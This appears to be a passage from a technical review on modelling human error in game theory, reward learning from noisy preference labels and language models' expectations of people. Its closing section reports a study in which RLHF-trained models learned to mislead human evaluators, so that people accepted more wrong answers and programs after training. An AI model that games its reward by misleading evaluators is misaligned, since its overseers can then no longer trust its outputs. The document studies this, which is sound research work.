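*Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2013) compared these models with quantal response equilibrium and others, using data from ten published experiments with a total of 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. Each model was fitted to nine-tenths of the games and scored by the probability it gave to people's actual choices in the remaining tenth. The main complaint against quantal response equilibrium was that it was flexible enough to fit whatever data it was given, and this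 test gives no credit for such a fit. Nash equilibrium could be scored only with an added error rate, because in 82% of the games people made choices that every equilibrium ruled out.

Quantal response equilibrium predicted better than the models of limited depth on about half of the data sets and worse on most of the others. Quantal level-k, which includes both kinds of error, predicted best overall, and by a clear margin on the pooled data. People apparently stop reasoning early and also make mistakes more often when a mistake loses them little. But some of the best-fitting parameter values made no sense under the model's interpretation, so Wright and Leyton-Brown put softmax errors into the cognitive hierarchy instead. They recommend the resulting model, quantal cognitive hierarchy, which has fewer parameters and predicts better.

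They also re-estimated τ for the original cognitive hierarchy and got a value between 0.51 and 0.59, about a third of the recommended 1.5. At 0.55, 58% of players are at level 0 and only 11% think two or more steps ahead. Part of the drop may occur because the model assumes higher-level players never make mistakes, so any mistake counts as level-0 play. The right value also seems to vary by game. In the guessing game, τ = 0.55 predicts an average of 42.5 and τ = 1.5 predicts 33.5, while matching Nagel's average of 36.7 requires a τ of about 1.1.

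### What does level 0 do?

Every higher level responds, directly or indirectly, to level 0, so a wrong assumption about level 0 affects the whole model. In nearly all studies, level 0 chooses at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, point out that this is often implausible, for instance when one option pays everybody very little whatever happens. They tested simple rules that a person could follow without thinking about the other player's aims, such as choosing the option with the best worst case, the highest possible payoff or the fairest outcome. Their preferred version adds up several such features, using four fitted weights. It greatly improved predictions, including those of models not used to choose the features.

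The assumption about level-0 players matters even more when the aim is to learn how deeply people think. Suppose that level-0 players in the matching-pennies games choose the option with the highest possible payoff, and choose at random only when there is a tie. In the 320 game, level-0 row players then pick Top, and the observed choices imply that 32% of players are at level 0, 64% at level 1 and 4% at level 2. These shares give exactly the same predictions for the other two games as the earlier shares did, 50% and 50% in one and 4% and 84% in the other, so a forecaster has no reason to care which account is right. But most of these people think two steps ahead under the earlier account and only one under this one, and the three games can't show which is correct.

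### What language models expect of people

A designer can build any of these models into an agent, but language models already have expectations about people that nobody chose for them. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) examined these expectations in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $11. They took 9,831 problems from a large public data set in which at least 15 people had answered each problem. They tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, all long since superseded by newer models.

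The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before predicting a person's choice. A correlation of 1 in the first column would mean that the model always predicted the person would choose the gamble with the higher expected value.

| | With the higher expected value | With people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
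| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People | 0.48 | |

The stronger models predicted that people would nearly always choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which real people don't do. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions didn't closely match either expected value or human choices, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. Reasoning improved GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human choices but increased its mean squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. One reason is that, with reasoning, the models gave the same answer every time, even on problems where people were split. In softmax terms, their λ was far too high. But the results were similar when the models estimated the share of people choosing each gamble, so repeated identical answers can't be the whole explanation. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys,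 its answers were less rational and closer to the humans' actual choices.

Departing from expected value isn't always a mistake, since someone who takes the certain $5 may simply dislike risk.

Liu and colleagues then tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. They borrowed an experiment in which people saw 47 choices made by somebody else and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is better evidence than taking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the human one at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for electric shocks. The human ranking for sweets correlated at 0.98 with Bayesian inference that assumes softmax choice. People, too, expect others to choose sensibly, which helps explain why a model's account of human behaviour can look right to users and still predict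 badly. However, rankings are weak evidence of how many mistakes the models allow for, because different values of λ can produce the same order.

### Guessing games against people

The guessing game provides a similar test, because the best guess depends on what a player expects the others to guess. Alekseenko and colleagues (2025), whose results Teo cites, found that language models guessed about 18, while people guessed about 37. A guess of 18 is best only if everyone else averages 27, so these models expected the other players to reason most of a step further than people do.

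Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models against records from MobLab, a platform for economics games. In one task the models imitated people's first guesses. The score is the average distance a model's guesses would have to move to match the human distribution. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored 19.1, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 35.5. A model that always guessed 0 would get a score equal to the average human guess. If the MobLab players guessed about as high as Nagel's, the two GPT models were close to treating people as perfect reasoners.

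In another task the models played to win and could see the group's averages from earlier rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 won most often, in 17% of sessions, followed by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 at 16%. GPT-5.6 Sol won 10% and GPT-5.4 won 8%. Whether 17% is a good result depends on the size of the group, since a player would win that often by chance among six players but only 5% of the time among twenty. The models can still be compared with each other. GPT-4.1, an older model that doesn't reason before it answers, won twice as often as GPT-5.4, so better reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee a better guess about people. Strong models don't necessarily do badly, though, since Claude Opus 5 won nearly as often as the leaders.

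The models' accuracy also depends on how researchers ask. Huang and colleagues had the models imitate one person at a time, and separately had them state the whole distribution of human choices. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated the distribution. Over all the games, GPT-5.4's average distance from the human distribution fell from 31.4 to 9.4, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 26.7 to 8.9. These models contain better information about human error than their imitations show, so a designer who needs an error model may do better to ask for the distribution directly.

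Teo studied language models as players and concluded that each reasons at a fixed level that depends on the type of game and doesn't change during play. The evidence comes from a working draft on Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, each model mostly guessed one or two numbers. Guesses mostly fell as models got larger, up to 14 billion parameters, but the largest model guessed 44.4 at every setting. That is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, or two steps of reasoning if the starting point is 100 but less than one if it is 50. Making the output more random spread the guesses around a single peak but didn't produce the several clusters that human guesses form. Pooling guesses from differently configured models came closer to the human spread.

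Teo's second game gives four players 20 tokens each per round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so each contribution benefits the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens. People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round. Average contributions rose slightly for models of every size, and the largest model kept contributing even when the instructions marked the last round. This failure to cut back may be a limitation of small models, since Teo notes that in a benchmark of 25 models, including larger ones, the models did stop cooperating at the end.

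### Working out how far an opponent thinks

A good model of an opponent should change with the opponent. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The test required games in which players at each level of reasoning make a different move, which rules out many familiar games. If two players claim items from a shared pool, for example, the best reply to any claim is to take the rest, so a level-2 player makes the same claim as a level-0 player.

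In one of the four games, each player picks a number from 50 to 70 and receives that amount. Picking exactly 2 less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and picking exactly 1 less earns a bonus of 8. Level 0 picks 70, level 1 picks 68, level 2 picks 66, and so on. The models faced opponents from level 0 to level 9. In half of the experiment they read a description of the opponent's depth, and in the other half they saw 30 of its past moves. The table shows how often the models chose the move exactly one level above the opponent, given as a range across the four models.

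| Game | Depth described in words | 30 past moves shown |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers from 50 to 70 | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Five-player ring version | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When given a description, three of the models did well even against opponents who reasoned many levels deep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest in every game, though it was usually only one level short. It worked out each best response correctly but took too few steps.

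The scoring may account for some of the collapse in the last two games, which looks like a failure to read the opponent. The past moves contained softmax errors, with λ = 10 on payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the first game, a level-1 opponent still picks 68 about 96% of the time, so its level is obvious. The level is less obvious in the Nash demand game, where each player demands up to 20 and gets it if the two demands total 20 or less. If they total more, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent who expects a demand of 20 should demand 19, but at this λ it does so only 41% of the time and demands 18 or 17 most of the rest of the time.

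Zhang and Sarkar count 18 as the right answer to this opponent because it is the best response to 19. Against the moves the opponent actually makes, 18 earns 5.9 on average, while 15 earns 10.5. A model that allowed for the opponent's errors and maximised its own payoff would choose 15, and the level-k classification would count it as wrong by three levels even though it played better.

The opponent's errors also make its level of reasoning harder to infer. At λ = 1, the same level-1 opponent in the first game picks 68 only about one time in ten, and the models' accuracy fell at lower values of λ. The models did better in trials where their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected them to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40% of these trials and 19% of the others. This is only a correlation, and such reasoning may be more common in easier trials.

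A much longer record of an opponent's moves can help. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with language models in rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots, with 300 rounds per game. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 found the patterns of the simpler bots sooner than people did and won more often overall. The open model GPT OSS 120B did worse than people, and its win rate fell as the games went on.

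To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and repeatedly improves programs, to find short programs that predicted each player's next move. The program that fitted people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The Gemini programs counted what the opponent tended to play after each of its own previous moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept a still more detailed record. None of the programs accounted for the possibility that the opponent was modelling the player in return, so Wang and colleagues class all the players as level 1. In this game the frontier models' advantage came from tracking finer patterns, not from extra levels of reasoning. The programs describe average behaviour and may not match how people or models decide.

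These results are compatible with the finding that models overestimate human rationality. Liu and colleagues gave their models no record of the person's earlier choices, so the models had to rely on a general idea of how people behave, whereas Wang and colleagues gave theirs hundreds of moves by a bot that played in regular patterns. A frontier model can start with the wrong idea of an opponent and still learn to beat it, provided the opponent keeps making the same mistakes and the model can observe them.

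### A contest without a record

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, set up a version of the Colonel Blotto game in which players could not observe one another. Two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. The contest matched every submitted plan against every other plan once.

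The natural level-0 plan is an even split, with about 11 trips to each of the nine states. Giving up one state frees enough trips to put 12 in each of the other eight, which beats the even split by eight states to one. Each further level gives up one more state. Level 4 leaves five states, the smallest majority, and a plan that gave up another would have to win a state with very few trips.

About half of the human plans were at level 4, and these plans won significantly more matches than level-0 plans in all three tournaments. Lower levels gave no clear advantage. In the third tournament, 207 human plans competed against 207 plans from language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. People took all the top ten places. They won an average of 4.63 states per match, and the models won 4.37. Among the models' plans, 27% were at level 0 and 19% at level 4, compared with 7% and 48%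 for people. The models also heavily favoured a few numbers, with 43% of their allocations to individual states ending in 1.

So the models assumed that people reason more than they do in the guessing game, but often reasoned too little themselves in Blotto. The guessing game has a famous solution, and a model that reasons towards it will go further than real people do. Blotto has no single best plan to find or remember, and an even split is an easy default. The choice of models also matters, because the pool included some very small ones, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average score more than four times that of the worst. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

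The people in this Blotto contest hardly changed their plans when language models joined, but people do adjust in the guessing game. *Humans Expect Rationality and Cooperation from LLM Opponents in Strategic Games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment with cash payments in which people guessed significantly lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. The difference probably lies in the games. Someone who expects a more rational opponent knows to guess lower, but a Blotto player with the same expectation still doesn't know which states to give up.

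Guessing 0 can also be an overreaction. If a large group of models all guess 18, as in the results of Alekseenko and colleagues, the winning number is about 12, which is closer to 18 than to 0. Each side would then guess less accurately because it expects the other to be more rational than it is.

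## Learning goals from feedback that contains errors

An agent that is learning what people want has only a record of their choices, and what it infers from that record depends on the mistakes it assumes they make. It has no score to show whether it understood them, whereas an agent that plays against people soon finds out by winning or losing.

### From comparisons to rewards

Much of this record consists of pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers, A and B, and marks the better one. The standard error model for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards the person attaches to the answers, then

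P(A beats B) = exp(λ × r(A)) / (exp(λ × r(A)) + exp(λ × r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is softmax choice with two options. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers often leave λ out, which is the same as setting it to 1.

To fit the rewards, the learner looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises the average of a loss,

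L(winner, loser) = −ln P(winner beats loser)

which is small when the rewards predict the choice and large when they don't. With a single pair the answer is simple: if A wins a share s of many comparisons, the fitted gap is ln(s / (1 − s)) / λ. At λ = 1, an answer that wins 73% of the time comes out 1 ahead. Gaps also add up, so if A is 1 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of C, A should beat C 88% of the time.

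People rarely judge the same pair many times, so researchers usually train a neural network to fit the judgements by computing a reward from the answer itself. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early example of this method, estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a newer method, has no separate reward model. It applies the same likelihood to the language model being trained, and treats an answer's reward as higher the more training has raised that answer's probability.

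### Random flips and fixed biases

Suppose A is really 2 better than B, and λ = 1. A then wins 88% of comparisons. Now suppose that one label in five comes out reversed, whatever the answers, because people misclick. This is the constant tremble from game theory, added on top of softmax. A's share of wins falls to

0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 12% = 73%

and a learner that ignores the flips infers a gap of 0.99, about half the true one. The order survives as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. The sizes shrink, and large gaps shrink the most:

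| True gap | A wins without flips | A wins with 20% flips | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 1.39 |

No inferred gap can exceed 1.39, because even a terrible answer wins a fifth of its comparisons by accident.

This does little harm when an agent only has to pick the better of two answers, but it can make an agent take bad risks. Suppose an action will lead to either a useful fix, worth 2 more than doing nothing, or a wiped disk, worth 8 less. The action is worth taking only if the chance of a wiped disk is below 20%. If the agent learned both values from comparisons with doing nothing, and a fifth of the labels were flipped, it values the fix at 0.99 and the wiped disk at −1.39. It will then accept up to a 42% chance of wiping the disk.

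A fixed bias is worse because it can reverse the learner's ranking. Suppose evaluators overrate confident-sounding answers by 3, and B is the confident one. A is still 2 better, but B looks 1 better, so evaluators choose A only 27% of the time and the learner infers a gap of −1. More data makes the learner more confident in the wrong order, as the standard error of that estimate falls from about 0.23 after 100 comparisons to about 0.02 after 10,000. Evaluators with false beliefs can cause the same reversal.

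### Correcting for random flips

If the learner knows how often labels flip, it can undo the damage. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss with

corrected loss = ((1 − ε) × L(winner, loser) − ε × L(loser, winner)) / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the flip rate. At ε = 0.2, each label counts 4/3 times as recorded and −1/3 times in reverse. In the example, A wins 72.8% of comparisons and loses 27.2%, so the effective weight on A is 0.728 × 4/3 − 0.272 × 1/3 = 0.88. That is the share A would have won without flips, and the fitted gap returns to 2. The same cancellation works for any pair. A label is right with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, and when one averages the corrected loss over both cases, the terms for the reversed label cancel and the loss on the true label remains.

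An older remedy, conservative DPO, has a plus sign where the corrected loss has a minus sign, so the learner treats every label as only 80% certain. This can prevent overfitting, but it has the same effect as flipping more labels in data that already contains flipped ones. In the example, it shrinks the inferred gap from 0.99 to 0.56.

The correction depends on ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows ε. In practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts held-out data. The data can contain some evidence about ε. If the true gaps are 2 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 4 between A and C, the gaps estimated from flipped labels are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. Bradley-Terry requires the first two to sum to the third, and they don't. But this test works only if the softmax model is otherwise correct.

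Overestimating ε can do more harm than underestimating it. A learner that assumes 10% when the truth is 20% infers a gap of 1.30, which is too small but better than it would get with no correction. A learner that assumes 20% when the truth is 10% calculates that A should win 101% of the time. No finite gap fits that, so the reward for A keeps growing as long as training continues.

Random flips also make data less valuable. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of language models, a flip rate of ε multiplies the bound on the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). Since the bound falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, matching the bound for error-free labels takes 2.8 times as much data at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as much at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%.

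Recent methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested one such method by flipping labels at random. With 10% of labels flipped, ordinary DPO won 45.9% of comparisons against DPO trained on the original labels. With 30% flipped, it won 34.5%. The paper's method gives less weight to labels that look flipped. It doesn't reverse them, because at most half of the labels it flagged were actually flips, so reversing them would have corrupted at least as many labels as it fixed. Its models beat DPO trained on the original labels at every flip rate, possibly because the original labels also contained errors. However, the comparisons were judged by another learned reward model, and random flips are an easy kind of error to handle.

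*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) drops the assumption of a single rate and lets the probability of a flip differ from one comparison to the next. This is more realistic, but it creates a deeper problem if the probability can exceed one half, because the labels may then not show which answer people want. When A wins 27% of the time, the true gap may be −1 with no flips or +2 with a flip rate of 80%. Both explanations predict the same labels, but people prefer A only in the second.

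### Behaviour alone cannot identify a goal

The same ambiguity affects all behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a reward function, and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. With the right planner, any goal fits any behaviour. Suppose the learner knows exactly what the reviewer of server commands would do in every situation. Several accounts still fit:

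| What the reviewer wants | How the reviewer chooses |
|---|---|
| A safe server | Sensibly, but skims some commands |
| A damaged server | By planning for the opposite of that goal, and skimming some commands |
| To press exactly the buttons the record shows, misclicks included | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a routine that ignores goals |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Any pair that fits must generate the reviewer's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The last two accounts come close to that minimum, because each consists of the policy and a few extra lines of code. The damaged-server account is only slightly longer than the sensible one, since it reverses the sign of the goal and then reverses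 it again in the planner. A preference for simplicity therefore can't rule out a reviewer who wants nothing or distinguish a goal from its opposite.

These results depend on using a programming language in which such operations are short. In a contrived language, the sensible account could have the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the sensible account is considerably more complex than the empty ones. An account of human bias has to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds about it. Even without the conjecture, an agent that can't tell a goal from its opposite has a serious problem.

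An agent's regret is the reward it misses by not following the best policy for the person's true goal. If the agent assumes nothing about the planner, then for any policy it follows, some goal consistent with the evidence would give it at least half of the maximum possible regret.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). In his "easy" version of the problem, the learner has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open. The learner can use the table to imitate the person perfectly, but to do better than the person, it has to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. It can't learn that by predicting the person more accurately. He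 therefore called the model of the person's mistakes "the main affair".

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving, where people act almost rationally. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company, because he expects a full account of human mistakes to be no easier to write than a full account of human behaviour. Unlike the result about simplicity, this judgement has not been proved. The difficulty also matters less if an agent only needs to match a competent person.

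### Assumptions that make inference possible

People constantly infer one another's goals, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about goals or planning that cannot be learned from observing behaviour. The simplest such assumption is that people are roughly competent.

Simulations by Shah and colleagues show how much a learner can benefit from initially assuming that the agent it observes plans well. Their learner used a neural network to model planning, and fitted the network and the goals together to the behaviour of simulated walkers on a grid. When the network started untrained, it correctly predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves on new grids, but an agent pursuing the inferred goals earned only 2.6% of the available reward. When the researchers first trained the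 network to plan well, it predicted only 64% of the moves, but an agent pursuing the inferred goals earned 88.5% of the reward.

Another way to supply the missing assumption is to use tasks with known goals. If the learner knows what somebody wants in one task, it can work out how that person plans, and then use this to infer what they want in another. Shah and colleagues tested this on twelve kinds of simulated walker, including perfect, short-sighted and overconfident planners, each with and without softmax noise. The table shows the average share of the available reward earned by planning for the inferred goals.

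| Learner | Share of available reward |
|---|---|
| Assumes perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumes softmax choice | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner, starting from competent planning | 86.4% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 examples with known goals | 89.5% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the approximation reduced performance substantially. When the walker was a perfect planner, a learner that used an exact planning method earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learner trained on known goals. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. That conclusion depends on the exact method making the right assumption about the walker. The exact method averaged 71.9% over all twelve walkers, and earned just 8.7% when the walker was a perfect planner with softmax noise.

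This approach also assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks, but they have habits specific to each domain. And it requires somebody to know what their goal is. The Claude Code testers who let a dangerous command through were told to do a coding task, but some of them may have mainly wanted to finish.

A learner can also combine several types of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues use comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops, and treat each as a softmax choice from a different set of options. A comparison is a choice between two courses of action, a demonstration is a choice of move at every step, and an emergency stop is a choice of when to halt the robot. The learner fits one reward function to all three. If somebody handles the controls badly but answers comparisons well, the comparisons can correct what the learner infers from the demonstrations.

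More types of feedback don't by themselves solve the identification problem. Answers to comparisons are also behaviour, and a reversed goal with a reversed planner fits them equally well. Additional types of feedback become useful once the learner assumes that the person has the same goal across all of them and expresses it better than chance.

### What a wrong error model costs

Ghosal and colleagues fitted λ separately for each type of feedback by giving simulated people four known goals and collecting five pieces of feedback on each. When people made softmax choices, so that the learner had the right kind of model and only λ could be wrong, the fitted λ worked almost as well as the true one. It worked much better than the default of 1 when people were noisier than a λ of 1 implies.

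Overestimating λ did more harm than underestimating it. If a person's real λ is 0.5 and one option is better by 2, the person will pick the worse option 27% of the time. A learner that assumes λ = 5 gives this mistake a probability of 1 in 22,000, so a single mistake is almost enough to make it reject the true goal. A learner that assumes λ = 0.1 gives it a probability of 45%, so a mistake hardly changes its estimate of the goal. The simulated learners inferred each goal from only five pieces of feedback, so mistakes had little chance to average out.

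Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend a low estimate of λ when its value is uncertain, which means assuming more noise. This would be a mistake with the corrected loss for flipped labels, where assuming too much noise can make the rewards grow without limit.

The value of λ also affects which type of feedback a learner should ask for. When simulated people had a high λ, demonstrations revealed more than comparisons because they involve many more options. At a low λ, comparisons revealed more, because a noisy demonstrator often makes moves that reveal nothing about the goal, and a well-chosen comparison leaves those moves out. In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Fitting λ improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting λ helped most when the learner could choose which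 type to request.

Fitting λ can partly make up for a systematic bias as well. It helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, though a learner given the true bias often did far better. It didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best λ for these optimists varied from one goal to another, and when the bias was strong, softmax explained their behaviour about equally badly under every candidate goal.

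Some biases can even make goals easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan start from the standard rule for planning, in which the value of a situation is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. They change one part of this rule at a time. Replacing the choice of the best action with a softmax makes behaviour noisy, distorting the probabilities makes it optimistic, and discounting the future more heavily makes it short-sighted. In small random decision problems, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality (all but loss aversion) had at least one setting at which an observer who modelled the irrationality correctly learned more about the goals of an irrational person than of a rational one.

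A rational person always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 or by 3, so their choices don't reveal the size of the gap. A softmax chooser at λ = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% when it is 3, so an observer who sees many choices can estimate the gap as well as which option is better.

Chan, Critch and Dragan found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible goals, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the goal, so the observer learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, so the observer gained about half the information needed to identify the goal, in effect narrowing four possibilities to two.

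These gains require a precise model of the irrationality, which is rarely available for a real person. The same biases mislead an observer who makes the default assumption of softmax. For instance, a short-sighted walker takes a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for the walker to consider. An observer who assumes softmax concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. Allowing for short-sightedness avoided much of this error, even when the observer used the wrong formula for it. All of the people in these experiments were simulated.

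Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the difference between the assumed and the real policy by KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree and grows when the model gives low probability to things the person does. When actions can vary continuously, the two policies can be arbitrarily close by this measure, and the learner can still infer a reward whose squared error is more than half of the largest value possible.

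The proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. Suppose actions run from 0 to 1, and the learner assumes that people who value low actions mostly choose low ones. The person does value low actions, but chooses actions in a tiny interval next to 1 more often than the learner assumes. The interval is so narrow that the person's actual policy is almost identical to the assumed one. If the data consists of one action inside that interval, the learner concludes that the person values high actions.

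Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The person's quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions, and a random sample would almost never fall in such a narrow interval.

They also prove a reassuring result under stronger conditions:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The right side averages over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, which lowers the bound on the error by about 30%. The constant c measures how strongly action probabilities respond to changes in the reward. If behaviour hardly depends on the goal, as with the driver who planned seven steps ahead, c is close to zero and the bound is useless.

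The main condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues show that the condition can fail on a small grid, where going up is the best move when the reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. They also assume that the data would single out one reward if the learner had the correct model of the person, so the bound doesn't address the identification problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

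For some biases, the theory can give very loose bounds. If the person misjudges how the world responds to actions, the bound on the divergence contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later. This factor is 2,500 at γ = 0.98, the value used in the grid experiments.

In the experiments, the errors stayed much smaller than the theory allows. Hong and colleagues had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players didn't account properly for gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. The learner inferred the pad's position from a policy trained to imitate these players. As the researchers moved the learner's model in steps from near-perfect play towards the imitated policy, the error in the inferred position fell, and no small mismatch caused a large error. This is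 encouraging, but the goal was a single number, and each step brought the model closer to the truth. In practice, researchers don't know which changes to a model of people will make it more accurate.

### One piece of feedback per task

Deployed language-model agents often get much less feedback than these methods assume. For example, a user may comment once on a finished report and then move on. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that get exactly one evaluation per task. Even an accurate evaluation has limited value in this setting, because the agent may learn that its attempt was poor without learning what a better one would look like.

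One method lets the agent make several more attempts after the user has left, working in copies of the original files. The agent grades these attempts itself, using the user's comment on its first attempt as a guide. Training then makes the better-graded attempts more likely. More attempts give the agent a better chance of finding a good solution, but errors in its grading can lead it to prefer a bad one.

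The training step compares each grade with the group's average, so some errors cancel. If the agent overrates all its attempts by 0.2, the differences between the grades stay the same. If it overrates only the attempts with long reports, the error remains and the agent learns to write long reports.

The comparison with the average is also why Tan and colleagues keep the user's score out of the group. Suppose five attempts are equally good, but the user gives the first 0.6 and the agent gives the other four 0.8. The average is 0.76, so training would discourage the first attempt and encourage the others.

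Tan and colleagues tested the method on office work and AI research tasks with two small open models, Gemma4-E4B-IT and Qwen3.5-9B. It improved performance during use more than the alternatives they tried, including training on the user's score alone, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Guidance from the user's comment reduced errors in choosing between attempts. However, the users were simulated by a software agent with a hidden list of criteria for each task, so the main experiments don't show how the method would fare with a user whose own judgement is consistently wrong.

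## Evaluators who are wrong in systematic ways

Researchers measure how often evaluators go wrong by giving them work known to be right or wrong and comparing their verdicts with the truth.

### Measured error rates

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's verdicts on language models' work before and after reinforcement learning. One small model answered questions about long passages, and another wrote programs. Models of human judgement supplied the reward for the answers. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train such a model, so they rewarded a program for passing two very simple tests. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched one another.

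Then 35 paid readers had three minutes to check each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to check each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Verdicts wrong, before | Verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
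| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The paper reports that the rate of accepted errors rose by 24.1% for questions and 18.3% for programs. These are percentage points, and in relative terms both rates rose by about 60%. The figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation, because the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training. People's approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved.

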